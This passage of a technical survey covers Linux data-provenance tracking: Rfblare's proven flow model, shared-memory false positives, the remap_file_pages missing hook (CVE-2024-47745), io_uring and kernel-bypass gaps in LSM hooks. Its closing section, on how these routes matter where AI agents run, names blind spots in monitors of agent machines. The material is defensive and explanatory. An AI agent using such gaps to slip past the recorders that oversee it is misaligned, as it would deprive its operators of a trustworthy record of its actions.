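| 5 | disable *p → r* | *se → p* | none |
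| 6 | disable *se → p* | none | none |
| 7 | enable *r → d* | *r → d* | (*r*, *d*), (*p*, *d*), (*se*, *d*), (*src*, *d*) |
| – | execute *r → d* | | |
| 8 | disable *r → d* | none | none |

The fourth observed event is where Rfblare departs from the older trackers. The flow *p → r* is still open when *se → p* opens, so the closure contains (*se*, *r*). Data from *src* could already have reached *se*, and composition therefore adds (*src*, *p*) and (*src*, *r*). When *r → d* opens later, the destination is paired with all four containers before it. (The paper's own table for this step omits (*r*, *d*), but its definition yields that pair and its next table includes the corresponding label.)

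The final set has ten pairs, and all ten flows took place in this run. If *p* were an ordinary file, the receiver could have copied its old contents before the sender wrote anything. The tracker would have observed the same eight events, but (*se*, *r*), (*src*, *r*), (*se*, *d*) and (*src*, *d*) would be false. The tracker cannot distinguish these two runs, so it has to include the four pairs in both.

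The order of composition keeps the set from growing more than necessary. If a flow from *b* to *c* closes before a flow from *a* to *b* opens, `Flows` contains (*b*, *c*) and (*a*, *b*) but not (*a*, *c*), because no data could have moved from *a* to *c* through these flows.

### The two propositions

Let *ω* be the sequence of events that the tracker observed and *x* a sequence of execute events. The two are compatible, written *ω* ⊢ *x*, if they can be merged into a single run in which every flow executes only while it is open. Let *A*(*x*) be the set of pairs (*a*, *b*) for which *x* carries data from *a* to *b*, directly or through other containers. In this notation, Georget and colleagues proved two things:

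1. **Soundness.** If *ω* ⊢ *x*, then *A*(*x*) ⊆ `Flows(ω)`. Whatever really happened, the tracker misses no flow.
2. **Completeness.** If (*a*, *b*) ∈ `Flows(ω)`, then there is some *x* with *ω* ⊢ *x* and (*a*, *b*) ∈ *A*(*x*). Every pair in the set could have occurred, so removing any of them would be unsafe.

The soundness proof goes through the run event by event. Suppose `Flows` covers all data movement so far and the run now executes *a → b*. That flow must be open, so (*a*, *b*) is in `Enabled`. `Flows` pairs *a* with every container whose data *a* might hold. Because `Flows` also includes all chains of open flows, it already pairs *b* with each of those containers, and the execution adds no new pairs. Disabling a flow removes no pairs, because data that has already moved stays where it is.

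To prove completeness, take any pair (*a*, *c*) in `Flows(n)`. By definition, there is a container *b* such that (*a*, *b*) was in `Flows(n − 1)` and a chain of open flows leads from *b* to *c*. Assume the proposition holds for the first *n* − 1 events, so some compatible run carries data from *a* to *b*. Executing the open flows along the chain in order extends that run to one that carries data from *a* to *c* and is compatible with everything the tracker observed.

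"Smallest" therefore means the smallest set that is safe for a tracker with this information. The model allows an open flow to execute any number of times, whereas a real read may fail and copy nothing. A tracker that also knew the outcome of each call could leave out some pairs.

### What Coq checked

Georget and colleagues checked their proofs with Coq, a proof assistant that verifies each logical step. This gives strong assurance that the algorithm has both properties in the model. Earlier completeness claims for Hi-Fi and LPM were based on analyses of hook placement and had no comparable proof about indirect flows.

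The proof does not cover the C code that implements the algorithm in the kernel, or show that the kernel fits the model. The model requires every movement of data to happen between an enable event and a disable event that the tracker observes. If a system call moves data without passing a hook, or a device writes directly to memory, the data moves through a flow that was never enabled, and the soundness proof no longer applies to the real system.

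Deciding which operations count as flows also required human judgment. Rfblare's list includes reads, writes, messages, new processes, mappings and signals between processes. It has no entry for creating a symbolic link, although the link's text can carry data. It has no separate entry for attaching a System V segment either, so coverage of those segments depends on the entry for mappings. The proof also excludes covert channels such as processor timing, and KBlare, on which Rfblare builds, ignores them completely.

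### Rfblare on Linux 4.7

Georget and colleagues implemented the algorithm in Linux 4.7. For most calls, an LSM hook enables the flow and a new hook, `syscall_before_return`, disables it. Some flows need no disabling hook because they cannot race with any other. For example, the kernel blocks writes to a program file while the program is running, so the flow from that file into memory cannot overlap with a change to the file.

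A hook runs when a process creates a mapping, but none runs when it removes one. The kernel already keeps lists of which processes have mapped each file and which files each process has mapped, and Rfblare consults these lists whenever it propagates labels. Rfblare treats a read-only mapping as a flow from the file to memory, and any other mapping as flows in both directions. It also monitors `mprotect`, which Hi-Fi does not. It does not need to react when a process removes a mapping, because it has already propagated every label that could have passed through the mapping.

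The original KBlare kept a list of the shared segments attached to each process, but if process A shared memory with B and B with C, its design failed to treat A and C as connected. Weir did not handle mappings at all, and a comment in Laminar's source code reads "XXX: Should do something about mmaped files." Georget and colleagues built a toy version of KBlare's method and found that whether a label reached the destination depended on the order in which the processes set up their mappings. Rfblare passed the label to the destination regardless of which mapping came last, and it also handled the test with the pipe correctly.

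To measure the overhead, they compiled the Linux kernel 30 times for each setting on an eight-processor virtual machine. They gave unique labels to between 0 and 2,000 of the source files.

| Configuration | Time in the kernel | Increase | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without Rfblare | 82.95 s | – | 170.8 s |
| Rfblare, no labelled files | 84.56 s | 1.9% | 170.1 s |
| Rfblare, 1,200 labelled files | 84.90 s | 2.3% | 170.9 s |
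| Rfblare, 2,000 labelled files | 86.92 s | 4.8% | 170.6 s |

Kernel time rose by about 2 to 5%, but elapsed time did not change significantly. Kernel time includes work on all eight processors and is only a small part of total processor time, since the compilers and other programs used nearly 1,200 seconds outside the kernel.

These figures do not show how much overhead the method would add to a provenance monitor. Rfblare updates labels in memory, whereas a provenance monitor also has to write a record to disk. A compilation mostly reads and writes files and starts processes, but a browser or database whose processes share many memory segments would make Rfblare pass labels through more open flows at each event. Georget and colleagues did not test such a program.

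### Four processes and one segment

Suppose four processes, P1 to P4, have all mapped the same segment for reading and writing. Each can write data that any of the other three can read, so there are 4 × 3 = 12 possible flows between ordered pairs of processes. If P1 writes one message and only P2 reads it, one flow has occurred and the other eleven are false. With *n* processes there are *n*(*n* − 1) pairs, so ten processes would give 90.

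If the record represents the segment as its own node, it needs only eight edges, one in each direction for each process, instead of an edge for each pair. The difficulty arises in queries. If each of the four processes has read 100 different files and P4 then sends a message, a backward trace from that message has to list all 400 files as possible sources, even if P4 never used the segment. For this reason, Pasquier and colleagues call shared memory a major source of false positives in CamFlow.

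Access permissions can reduce the number of pairs. If only P1 may write to the segment and the others may just read it, three pairs remain: P1 to P2, P1 to P3 and P1 to P4. Most processes map the same system libraries, but this does not connect every program to every other, because a mapping that no process can use to change the file carries data only from the file to the process. A monitor can rely on such permissions only if it records any later change to them.

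### Tracking individual accesses

To remove the remaining false pairs, a monitor would have to find out which processes actually used the segment. The kernel can do this one page at a time by withholding permission to access a page. The next access causes a trap, in which the processor stops the program and hands control to the kernel. The kernel can log the access, restore the permission and let the program continue, but it has to withdraw the permission again to catch another access.

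*ARM MTE Performance in Practice (Extended Version)* (2026) explains why tracing this way is slow. Changing page permissions takes a long time, and a page often also holds unrelated data, so the program traps on accesses that don't need tracing. The paper compares such a tracer with one that uses Arm's Memory Tagging Extension, a processor feature that attaches a small tag to each 16-byte block of memory and checks it against a tag in the pointer used to reach it. The second tracer gives the chosen data its own tag, logs each access to it and lets the program continue. The researchers tested it on a Pixel 8 phone by following key material through OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while the library created and verified RSA signatures.

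This tracer can track pieces of data much smaller than a page, but it was not designed as a provenance monitor. A program can set the tags in its own pointers, so hostile code could use the matching tag and avoid the trap. Page permissions are harder to evade because the kernel controls them.

A monitor could use page permissions with less overhead if it needed only the first access of each kind. In the example with four processes, the kernel would withhold each permission until a process first tried to read or write the page, then log that access and leave the permission in place. P3 and P4 never touch the segment, and P2 never writes to it, so the twelve pairs would shrink to one, from P1 to P2. In the Rfblare model, this would delay the enable event from the mapping to the first use. It would need a new hook where the kernel handles the trap, and it would help little once every process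 had both read and written the page.

Programs can also report their own use of shared data. *Auditable Shared Objects* (2025) studies shared data structures with an audit operation that reveals which processes have read which values. Recent work ensures that a curious reader who otherwise follows the rules cannot obtain a value without the audit revealing it. An intruder who controls a process could ignore the rules and exchange data through ordinary shared memory. Pasquier and colleagues suggest tracking data inside applications, for example by rewriting their compiled code, but say that the analysis and scalability of such records remain relatively unexplored.

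None of this work has yet become part of a standard provenance recorder. In *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026) examined eight provenance systems and five other tools that capture kernel events, and found that none verifies that the events it captures are enough for a complete record. They report that Linux 4.3 lacked hooks for operations such as unmapping memory and detaching shared segments, and that the kernel has since gained only some of the missing hooks. Rfblare does not need a hook for unmapping because it consults the kernel's own lists. It still needs a hook on every call that creates a mapping or changes its permissions, and Houssel and colleagues consider it an open question whether LSM's hooks are complete.

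## The remap_file_pages call, a missing hook added in 2024

Until September 2024, Linux lacked a security hook on `remap_file_pages`, one of the calls that change a process's memory mappings. This call makes some addresses in an existing shared mapping refer to different pages of the same file. A program can use it to move a small window of memory around a file too large to map all at once.

Few programs, if any, still need `remap_file_pages`. The Linux kernel documentation's *remap_file_pages() system call* mentions one database product that used it on 32-bit machines. Linux 4.0 (2015) replaced its code with a simpler emulation. In the patch, Kirill Shutemov reported finding no real users in Debian's source code or in any ALT Linux package. But any process can make the call, including one an intruder controls.

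### A check that each caller has to make

The kernel function `do_mmap` creates mappings. It does not call the hook, `security_mmap_file`, so each caller has to call the hook first. The code for `mmap` and the code that attaches System V segments did so, but the code for `remap_file_pages` did not.

PeX, the tool that Zhang and colleagues ran on Linux 4.18.5, finds missing checks by comparing callers. For each hook, PeX looks for functions that some part of the kernel reaches only after calling that hook, and it treats these functions as privileged. It then searches for other paths from a system call to the same functions and warns if a path lacks the hook. With nearly every kernel option turned on, the search for missing LSM hooks took just under three hours and produced 1,017 groups of warnings.

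Zhang and colleagues manually reviewed these and the warnings about other kinds of permission check, then reported 36 errors. Kernel developers confirmed 14 of them. The paper marks the other 22, including `remap_file_pages`, as ignored.

### The exchange of March 2019

Tong Zhang, the lead author of PeX, first reported the missing hook in Linux 4.14.61. Developers answered that the new mapping takes its permissions from the old one. On 25 March 2019, Zhang raised it again in *Repost* (2019), a message to the kernel's security mailing list. Zhang was concerned that a process could pass SELinux's check with one mapping, then remap it to a different file or a different region of the same file.

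Two replies came the same day under the same title. Shutemov (2019) asked for an example of something bad that the check would prevent. Smalley (2019), the SELinux maintainer who had earlier discussed the missing pipe hooks, went through what the hook would receive:

- The kernel takes the file from the existing mapping, so the caller cannot substitute another.
- The caller must pass zero for the permissions, and the kernel copies them from the existing mapping.
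- The kernel ignores all but one of the caller's flags, and the existing mapping must already be a shared one.

Smalley concluded that everything relevant to SELinux's check would be the same as when the process created the mapping, so a second check would only repeat the first. This answered Zhang's concern about a different file. A process could move to a different region of the file, but the hook has no parameter for the page offset, so SELinux could not have based a decision on it.

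### What the reply overlooked

Smalley had considered what the caller supplies, but the result of `do_mmap` also depends on a compatibility setting of the process. Linux has this setting for old programs that expect to execute any memory they can read. When it is on, `do_mmap` adds execute permission to most readable mappings. If a process turned the setting on after creating a mapping, the remapped pages could become executable without any hook having approved it.

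SELinux policies can forbid memory that is both writable and executable, because an intruder could write new code there and run it. The missing hook let a process bypass that rule. A second check would also have differed from the first, because the hook accounts for the setting when it passes the permissions to a security module.

Han, in *[PATCH] mm* (2024), traced the problem to the rewrite for Linux 4.0. The old code changed the process's page table directly and ignored the compatibility setting. The emulation that replaced it calls `do_mmap`, so it picked up that function's side effect. Neither version had the hook, but its absence allowed this bypass only after the rewrite, for more than nine years. A similar bypass, through one of Linux's asynchronous I/O interfaces, already had a vulnerability number from 2016.

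### The repair and the deadlock

In September 2024, Han added the missing hook call in another patch headed *mm*. He included a short program demonstrating the bypass, the kind of example Shutemov had requested five years earlier. PeX could not have supplied such an example because it examines source code and does not generate attacks. Smalley approved the patch, which added four lines to the kernel. Moore, in *[GIT PULL] lsm/lsm-pr-20240920* (2024), sent it to Torvalds for Linux 6.12. The vulnerability became CVE-2024-47745. OSV, a public vulnerability database, lists its severity as 7.8 out of 10 in *CVE-2024-47745* (2024).

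About a week later syzbot (2024), an automated system that tests the kernel with generated programs, triggered a warning of a possible deadlock. The conflict was with the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which computes hashes of files so that someone can detect changes to them. It could arise as follows:

1. `remap_file_pages` locks the process's memory map.
2. While holding this lock, it calls the new hook, which runs IMA.
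3. IMA requests the lock on the file's inode.
4. Another thread already holds the inode lock and is waiting for the memory map, so neither thread can continue.

The hook was inside the locked region because the kernel has to hold the lock while it reads the existing mapping's permissions. If the kernel released the lock before calling the hook, another thread could change the mapping between the check and the remapping. In the thread *possible deadlock in process_measurement*, Sassu (2024) and Moore discussed removing the inode lock from IMA instead.

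The second repair, Shutemov's *mm* patch of October 2024, divides the locked region in two. The kernel first locks the memory map for reading, records the mapping's file and flags, and releases the lock. It calls the hook with no lock held, then locks the map for writing and checks the file and flags again. If either has changed, the system call fails.

This order has a small drawback for a provenance monitor. The hook now runs before several tests that can still make the call fail, so a module may record a remapping that never happens.

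### A missing check without a missing flow

The bypass was serious for SELinux, but it probably left very little out of a provenance record. According to Linux man-pages' *remap_file_pages(2)*, the call returns an error unless the address belongs to an existing shared mapping. The process must therefore have mapped the same file earlier, normally through a call that has the hook, and that mapping must still exist.

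In Rfblare's model, the pair (file, memory) is then already in `Enabled`. If the mapping is writable, (memory, file) is there too. Opening the same flows again leaves `Enabled` and its closure unchanged, and composing the closure with itself adds no pairs, so `Flows(n) = Flows(n − 1)`. A tracker would therefore compute the same set whether or not it observed the call.

The result can be checked against each thing that the call might change:

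| Property of the mapping | Can the call change it? | Effect on the record |
|---|---|---|
| File | no | none |
| Page offset | yes | none if the record treats each file as a single container |
| Read and write permission | no | none, because data can still move only in the same directions |
| Execute permission | yes, if the compatibility setting is on; since the repair, only if the hook approves | no new flow, but without the hook the record may misdescribe how the process could use the data |

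Suppose a process maps the first page of a payroll file and then uses `remap_file_pages` to switch the mapping to page 500, which lists the directors' salaries. The provenance record already contains `payroll → process`, so a backward trace from anything the process sends will include the file. A record that tracked individual pages would show the first page instead of page 500. The new hook would not correct this, because it does not receive the offset.

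Execute permission does not add a source of data either, since the process could already read the bytes it can now run. An investigator might still want to know which files supplied the code a process executed, and without the hook the record would show such a file as ordinary data. But a recorder that treats processes as black boxes cannot fully answer that question even with the hook, because an interpreter such as Python runs scripts that it has only read.

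The argument depends on the monitor having a record of the original mapping. If an administrator starts tracking a process after it has mapped a file, a monitor that relies only on logged mapping calls will have missed that mapping. A hook on `remap_file_pages` would have let such a monitor record the link if the process later made that call. CamFlow does not need the hook for this, because it examines the process's current memory structures each time the process sends or receives data.

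On kernels before 4.0, the call could hide a flow even if a hook were added. The code that Shutemov removed transferred a rearranged mapping from the file's ordinary list of mappings, which Rfblare consults, to a separate list. A port of Rfblare's method to such a kernel could have missed data passing through the rearranged mapping if it read only the ordinary list. Rfblare ran on Linux 4.7, where the emulation had already replaced that code.

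By contrast, the missing hook in the `tee` call mattered little for access control but broke the provenance record's link between two pipes. The severity of a missing hook for access control therefore does not reliably indicate how much it damages a provenance record.

### Repeating the analysis as the kernel changes

An analyst examining `remap_file_pages` in Linux 3.19 could have correctly concluded that the missing hook did not let a process gain execute permission. That conclusion became false in the next release, although the call's arguments and intended purpose had not changed. The IBM analyses of Linux 2.4 did not cover the call because it first appeared in version 2.5.46.

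PeX is public and fast enough to run on every release. Reviewing its warnings takes the most work, but developers could review only the ones that are new since the previous release. This should have drawn attention to the rewrite in Linux 4.0, because it created a new path to `do_mmap` without the hook, though somebody would still have had to notice the compatibility setting.

PeX also identifies privileged operations from the existing hooks. If no path to an operation has a hook, PeX has nothing to compare, even if that operation moves data. A provenance analysis has to start from the instructions that copy data, as Georget and colleagues' did, and also consider mappings that let data move later.

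The deadlock was found much faster than the missing hook because the kernel can check the order of its locks while it runs. It has no comparable check for whether a hook should have run, so syzbot could exercise `remap_file_pages` without triggering a warning about the omission.

*[PATCH RFC v2] mm* (Han, 2024) proposed moving the hook back into `do_mmap` so that future callers could not forget it. The hook would then run while the memory map was locked, which could slow the kernel or cause further deadlocks. As an alternative, Han suggested a helper function to apply the compatibility setting and call the hook before the kernel took the lock. Lorenzo Stoakes (2024), replying on the kernel mailing list, rejected the initial submission because Han had sent two conflicting patches at once, but agreed that `do_mmap` badly needed comments explaining how to use it. The October repair still left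 callers responsible for calling the hook.

Han listed five places in the kernel that call `do_mmap`. Han thought two of them, which set up memory for asynchronous input and output and for a processor security feature, needed no hook because they never create executable memory. That reason applies only to access control. To decide whether provenance capture needs a hook there, someone would have to check whether another process can reach the same memory.

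In 2026, developers repaired another gap in the mapping hooks, this one involving overlayfs, a file system that combines several directory trees into one and that container software often uses. When a process opens a file through overlayfs, the file it sees may stand in for a "backing" file in one of the underlying trees. Paul Moore explained in his *lsm* patch (2026) that `security_mmap_file` covered only the visible file, and he added a new hook for the backing file. His accompanying *selinux* patch (2026) corrected the checks for both `mmap` and `mprotect`. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-46054* (2026) reproduces the vulnerability record, dated 27 May.

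This missing check could also hide a flow. Suppose a build program writes a library into one of the underlying trees, and a process in a container later maps the library through overlayfs. A recorder using only the older mapping hook would produce two separate chains:

`build program → backing file`

`visible file → container process`

A backward trace from the container process would stop at the visible file unless the recorder also knew which backing file the visible file represented. The new hook gives a provenance module the information it needs to add `backing file → container process`, but the module has to use that information.

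In June, Cai Xinchen (2026) adapted the fix for the long-term 6.12 kernel, and the adapted version passed 135 overlay tests from the SELinux test suite. Developers can repeat such tests after each change, but the suite was written for access control, so the tests would still pass if a provenance module recorded only the visible file.

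## io_uring and hardware access that bypasses the kernel

io_uring is a Linux interface for fast input and output in which the kernel carries out every operation, but a program does not have to make a system call for each one. With kernel bypass, a program and a device exchange data directly, and the kernel only helps set up the exchange. A recorder at the system-call entrance misses the individual operations in both cases. A recorder at the kernel's objects captures most of them under io_uring but misses them under kernel bypass.

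### Many operations in one system call

Linux gained io_uring in version 5.1 (2019). Each switch between a program and the kernel takes time, which adds up on a server that makes hundreds of thousands of small reads a second. io_uring avoids most of these switches by keeping requests in queues, called rings, in memory that the program and the kernel share:

1. The program creates the rings with the system call `io_uring_setup` and maps them into its memory.
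2. It writes requests into one ring, for example to read 4,096 bytes of a file into a given buffer.
3. It calls `io_uring_enter`, and the kernel takes the requests from the ring and carries them out.
4. The kernel writes the results into another ring, where the program can read them without a system call.

In *lsm,io_uring*, Moore (2021) describes an option that can make the third step unnecessary as well. The program asks for a kernel thread that polls the ring and submits any requests it finds.

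Consider a program that puts two linked requests in a ring, one to read a payroll file and one to send the data through a socket that is already connected:

| What happens | System-call log | Flow reported at object hooks |
|---|---|---|
| The program writes both requests into the ring | nothing | none |
| The program calls `io_uring_enter` | two requests submitted | none |
| The kernel reads the file | nothing | `payroll → program` |
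| The kernel sends the data | nothing | `program → socket` |

The arguments of `io_uring_enter` include the number of requests but not their contents, so the system-call log shows how many operations the program requested but not which ones. In arguing for Forensix, Goel and colleagues claimed that a log of all system calls is enough to reconstruct any attack, but they assumed that each operation had its own system call.

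### The check that both routes share

The object hooks report both flows because io_uring reuses the kernel's ordinary code. In Linux 6.19.8, io_uring's read and write code (Debian's *rw.c*) calls `rw_verify_area` and then the file's own read or write function. The ordinary `read` and `write` calls do the same, and `rw_verify_area` contains LSM's file-permission hook. A program can also submit one request that reads again whenever new data arrives, and the kernel runs the check before each read.

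Hook reports do not match reads one to one. The kernel first tries a read without waiting. If the data is not ready, it may restart the whole operation later, and the hook fires a second time. If only part of the data arrives, the kernel may fetch the rest without repeating the check. In both cases, the provenance graph still contains the edge for the read.

The retry even helps with the race in `head file | wc`. When an io_uring read finds the pipe empty, the kernel abandons the read, waits for data and starts again, so the read is reported a second time, after the write.

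The kernel can queue some disk reads and finish them after `io_uring_enter` has returned. Rfblare ran on Linux 4.7, which did not have io_uring, and it treats a read as over when its system call returns. A port to a kernel with io_uring that kept this rule could close the flow before the data moved, and the soundness proof would no longer apply. The tracker would have to keep the flow open until the kernel reported the request as complete.

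The Linux kernel's table of io_uring operations has 65 entries. Besides reads and writes, they include opening, renaming and deleting files, making network connections and creating pipes. Where an io_uring operation leads to the same internal function as the corresponding system call, a hook inside that function covers both, but a hook nearer the system call's entry point would miss the io_uring operation. This matters for CamFlow's repair of `tee`, because `tee` is also an io_uring operation.

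Another entry in the table lets one ring post a message to another. It has no older system call as a counterpart, so the published analyses of hook placement do not cover it. Georget and colleagues' compiler plugin would have to start its analysis of io_uring from each function in the table instead of from the system call's entry, because `io_uring_enter` reaches those functions only through pointers and a polling thread reaches them without a system call.

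### Audit records and hooks in 2021

For its first two and a half years, io_uring had no audit records for individual operations and no hooks of its own. *Add LSM access controls and auditing to io_uring* (Moore, 2021) is a series of nine patches, posted in May 2021, to add both. The largest changes were to the main file of the audit subsystem, which Moore had to adapt to events that occur outside a system call.

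The new hooks concern the identity under which a request runs. A process can register its credentials with a ring and pass the ring to other processes, as it can any open file. Those processes can then submit requests under the registered credentials. If process A registers its credentials and process B uses them to read a payroll file, a recorder that identifies actors by credential, as Hi-Fi did, would log `payroll → A`, and a backward trace from B would miss the file.

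One of Moore's hooks, `uring_override_creds`, fires when a request is about to run under different credentials, so a provenance module could use it to log that B was acting as A. The other, `uring_sqpoll`, fires when a process asks for a polling thread. That thread runs with the credentials of whoever created the ring, and the kernel can then no longer match a request to the process that made it. To be safe, a record would have to list every process with access to the ring as a possible author of each request.

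Jens Axboe, who maintains io_uring, suggested making each new operation subject to auditing by default and requiring developers to opt out explicitly in the table. Moore adopted this design.

In *SELinux patches for v5.16*, Moore (2021) asked Torvalds on 1 November to merge the patches. Torvalds began to, then refused because he saw "no sign that this has been discussed with the io_uring developers". He objected to the process, not the code. Moore replied with links to four rounds of patches and to Axboe's suggestion. Torvalds acknowledged that he had missed the mention of these discussions in the original request, and he merged the patches within hours. That month's CamFlow release was for Linux 5.15.4, one version too early to include the new hooks.

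In io_uring's current operation table, 33 of the 65 operations are exempt from auditing, including reads, writes and some of the operations that send or receive network data. Opening a file and connecting to a server are still subject to auditing. An audit log can therefore show that a program opened a payroll file and connected to another machine, but not that it read the file and sent data to that machine. Anyone who builds a provenance graph from such a log has to assume that data flowed wherever an open file or connection allowed it, which produces many false edges.

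### Device commands without a hook

In 2022 io_uring gained an operation that passes a command straight to a device driver in a format that only the driver interprets. For example, a program can use it to send commands to a solid-state drive without going through a file system. These commands bypass the ordinary read and write path, so the file-permission hook does not cover them.

The operation reached the test releases of Linux 5.19 without a hook, about seven months after Torvalds had merged the controls for io_uring. The kernel audited new operations by default, but somebody had to remember to add a hook for each one. Moore (2022), in *lsm,io_uring*, expressed disappointment that the io_uring developers were still not discussing access controls with the security developers.

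Luis Chamberlain, who had not written the operation, proposed a hook for it in July 2022. A reviewer of the patch (Chamberlain, 2022) objected that every security module would now have to handle the details of every device subsystem. Moore was similarly concerned that it would be very difficult, and perhaps impossible, to determine within a module what a command does, so a module would probably allow either all commands for a device or none. Chamberlain answered that being able to refuse them all was better than nothing, and Moore accepted the patch with a small change.

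Moore (2022) resubmitted the hook in August, in *LSM hooks for IORING_OP_URING_CMD*, with a check for SELinux. The check compares the process with the device file and does not look at the command. Kroah-Hartman (2022) posted the hook for the stable 5.19 series in *lsm,io_uring* on 13 September, after the kernel's release.

A provenance module has the same difficulty as an access-control module but can handle it better, by adding edges in both directions between the process and the device whenever the hook fires. Moore expected that Smack, another security module, would have to treat each command as both a read and a write, and called this less than ideal. Doing so in access control means demanding permissions that a command may not need, whereas in a provenance record it is ordinary over-approximation and misses no flow between the process and the device. The record still cannot show which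 file on the drive was involved.

### AppArmor and Landlock in 2026

A hook has no effect on access unless a security module uses it. AppArmor, Ubuntu's default access-control module, gained its first io_uring checks, which cover credentials and polling threads, in Linux 6.7. In the notes for AppArmor 4.0.0 alpha1, the developers listed checks for device commands as still in progress.

On 16 March 2026, Choi (2026) reported in *AppArmor io_uring* that device commands on Ubuntu and Debian still went through without any LSM check. Choi found the gap while testing ublk, a system that lets an ordinary program act as a disk. A privileged container could create disks this way, and AppArmor rules restricting device access did not cover commands on a device file that was already open.

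Johansen (2026), in *AppArmor io_uring*, confirmed the report the same day. The first attempt to support device commands had run into problems, so the AppArmor developers released the other two checks without that support. Johansen wrote that support was coming and that the only obstacle was developer time.

AppArmor probably still lacks the check. *AppArmor updates for 7.1* (Johansen, April 2026) contained only bug fixes and clean-ups, and *AppArmor updates for 7.2-rc1* (Johansen, June 2026) listed no new features. The AppArmor changes that Torvalds merged on 30 October were also fixes to existing code.

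This gap is in AppArmor, not in the kernel's hooks. A provenance module on the same machine could register for the device-command hook and record every command, whether or not AppArmor checks it.

Landlock, a module that lets a program restrict its own access, uses none of the io_uring hooks. In June 2026 Bryam Vargas reported that io_uring device commands could bypass one of Landlock's restrictions on devices. Salaün, who maintains the module, replied in *Landlock* (2026) that it had no use for the hooks. A ring created by a restricted process inherits that process's restrictions, so the process gains no extra access by using it. If an unrestricted process hands over an open file or ring, Landlock treats that as the unrestricted process's decision and does not interfere.

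That reasoning works for access control but not for provenance monitoring. When one process passes an open payroll file to another, neither breaks a rule, but the second process can now read the payroll. The provenance record needs an edge for this transfer because it was deliberate.

### Drivers in user space

io_uring leaves the kernel in charge of the device. Kernel bypass does not. The Data Plane Development Kit (DPDK), for network cards, and the Storage Performance Development Kit (SPDK), for solid-state drives, let a program operate the hardware itself. An administrator usually detaches the device from the kernel's own driver first. The program then opens a device file, asks the kernel to let the device reach part of the program's memory, and maps the device's control registers. From then on it writes its commands into memory, and the device copies data to or from there by itself.

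All set-up goes through the kernel, and LSM has hooks for opening the device file, mapping it and sending it control requests. The kernel can therefore record which process took over which device, and when. It does not handle the packets or disk blocks that follow, so no hook can capture them.

Hardware access that bypasses the kernel creates a continuous flow, like a memory mapping, but with a device at one end. To avoid missing flows, a monitor can assume that data may move in both directions from set-up until the kernel withdraws the device's access to memory. Stopping when the process exits would be too early, because the device may still be finishing a transfer.

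For a network card, the other end of the flow could be any machine reachable through that card. The kernel doesn't handle the packets, so it can't use their addresses to narrow this down or add labels like Hi-Fi's to link one host's log to another's. The record therefore has to treat every file the program has read as possibly sent to any of those machines.

A process with direct access to a drive may have read or changed any block. When `mkfs` writes directly to a disk through the kernel, Hi-Fi logs those writes, but when a process bypasses the kernel, the log would contain only the set-up. If the administrator later returns the drive to the kernel and mounts a file system from it, every file there could depend on anything the process had received by then. The monitor should therefore connect the drive's node to all of those files when the kernel mounts the file system.

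### Remote direct memory access

Remote direct memory access (RDMA) lets a network adapter read or write the memory of a program on another machine. Clusters use it because it is much faster than sending data through both kernels. A program registers a region of its memory with the adapter through the kernel, creates a pair of queues for sending and receiving, and connects them to a pair on the other machine. It then puts transfer requests directly into the queues.

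The kernel handles the registration and normally creates the queues. LSM also has a hook that checks whether a program may use a particular partition of an InfiniBand network, one kind of network that carries RDMA. As with DPDK, the kernel does not handle the transfers themselves.

In a one-sided RDMA transfer, the remote adapter reads registered memory without the program that owns it running any instructions. If process A on one machine holds payroll data in a registered region and process B on another machine reads it, A has not sent anything, so no hook on A's machine records a send. A monitor that adds an edge from A to B only when A sends data would miss this transfer.

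The safe assumption is that data can flow between A and B, in whatever directions the registration permits, from the moment they connect until the kernel removes the registration or the connection. The edge has to start from the whole process rather than just the registered region, because A can copy anything from the rest of its memory into the region with ordinary instructions. To join the two machines' logs, each monitor would also have to record the identifiers of both queue pairs at set-up, since the adapter builds the packets and the kernel cannot label them.

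Among 64 connected processes, this gives 4,032 possible flows. When the processes are training one model together, most of these flows are real. In the usual method, each process computes an update from its own share of the data, and all of them combine their updates at every step, so data from each process influences all the others.

### GPU memory

A program that uses a graphics processor (GPU) opens a device file and sends control requests to the driver to allocate memory and create work queues. With many current drivers, it then submits work by writing to a queue in its own memory. The GPU copies the input from the program's memory, computes, and copies the results back, often without a system call for each step.

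Two processes can share GPU memory. Process A gets a handle to a buffer from the driver and passes it to process B, for example over a local socket, and B opens the handle through the driver. A's computations can then write to the buffer and B's can read from it. The kernel is involved in passing and opening the handle, but not in the later reads and writes.

Whether a monitor can use this information depends on the driver. LSM's hook for control requests supplies the device file and a request number, but the number's meaning varies by driver, as with io_uring's device commands. If the monitor can interpret the driver's requests, it can give each shared buffer its own node and connect only the processes that opened that buffer. Otherwise, it has to treat the whole GPU as one container and connect every process that uses it. Most of those edges would be false, because the driver normally keeps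 the memory of different processes apart.

CamFlow's rule for shared memory would not be enough here, because it adds edges only when a process sends or receives data through the kernel. A program could receive data over RDMA, process it on the GPU and send the result to another machine over RDMA without any such event. Rfblare's method handles this case if the monitor registers each device as an open flow. Let *m* be the program's memory, *g* a GPU buffer that it shares with another process, and *r* the RDMA connection. If (*r*, *m*) and (*m*, *g*) are in `Enabled`, the closure `Enabled*` contains (*r*, *g*) without any further event.

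### How common these routes are where agents run

An AI agent that edits files, runs commands and calls a model over the network needs none of these devices. The model probably runs on machines with GPUs, often linked by RDMA if the model is large, but these machines usually belong to the model's provider. The record on the agent's machine ends at the network connection. Cloud companies also use kernel bypass on the hosts that run their virtual machines. This does not affect a monitor inside a virtual machine as long as that virtual machine's kernel still handles the agent's packets and files.

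GPUs are the most likely exception, because an agent that runs machine-learning experiments needs one. On a desktop computer, many graphical programs open the GPU's device file, so treating the whole GPU as one container would connect most of them to each other. RDMA matters mainly for agents that work on a cluster. User-space drivers are rarer still, because an administrator normally has to give the program a whole device.

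io_uring is part of the standard kernel and needs no special hardware, so an agent's tools may use it without anyone having chosen it. Administrators can turn it off. According to Phoronix's *AppArmor Adds IO_uring Mediation & Some Performance Optimizations*, this has been easier to do for a whole system since Linux 6.6. Vargas (2026), in *Landlock*, argued that most sandboxes do not need io_uring, and proposed that Landlock should be able to block the creation of rings. A kernel setting or a system-call filter can already do this. For a recorder at the system-call entrance, disabling io_uring restores the individual operations to the log. For one that uses object hooks the benefit is smaller, and consists mainly in removing device commands and requests made under another process's credentials.

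For the other three routes, the simplest protection is to keep the device files out of the agent's container, which container software does by default. A monitor can confirm that they stayed out if it logs every time a process opens a device file or passes an open file to another process, because a process must either open a device file or receive one already open before it can use the hardware directly.

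## Between the hook and the stored log

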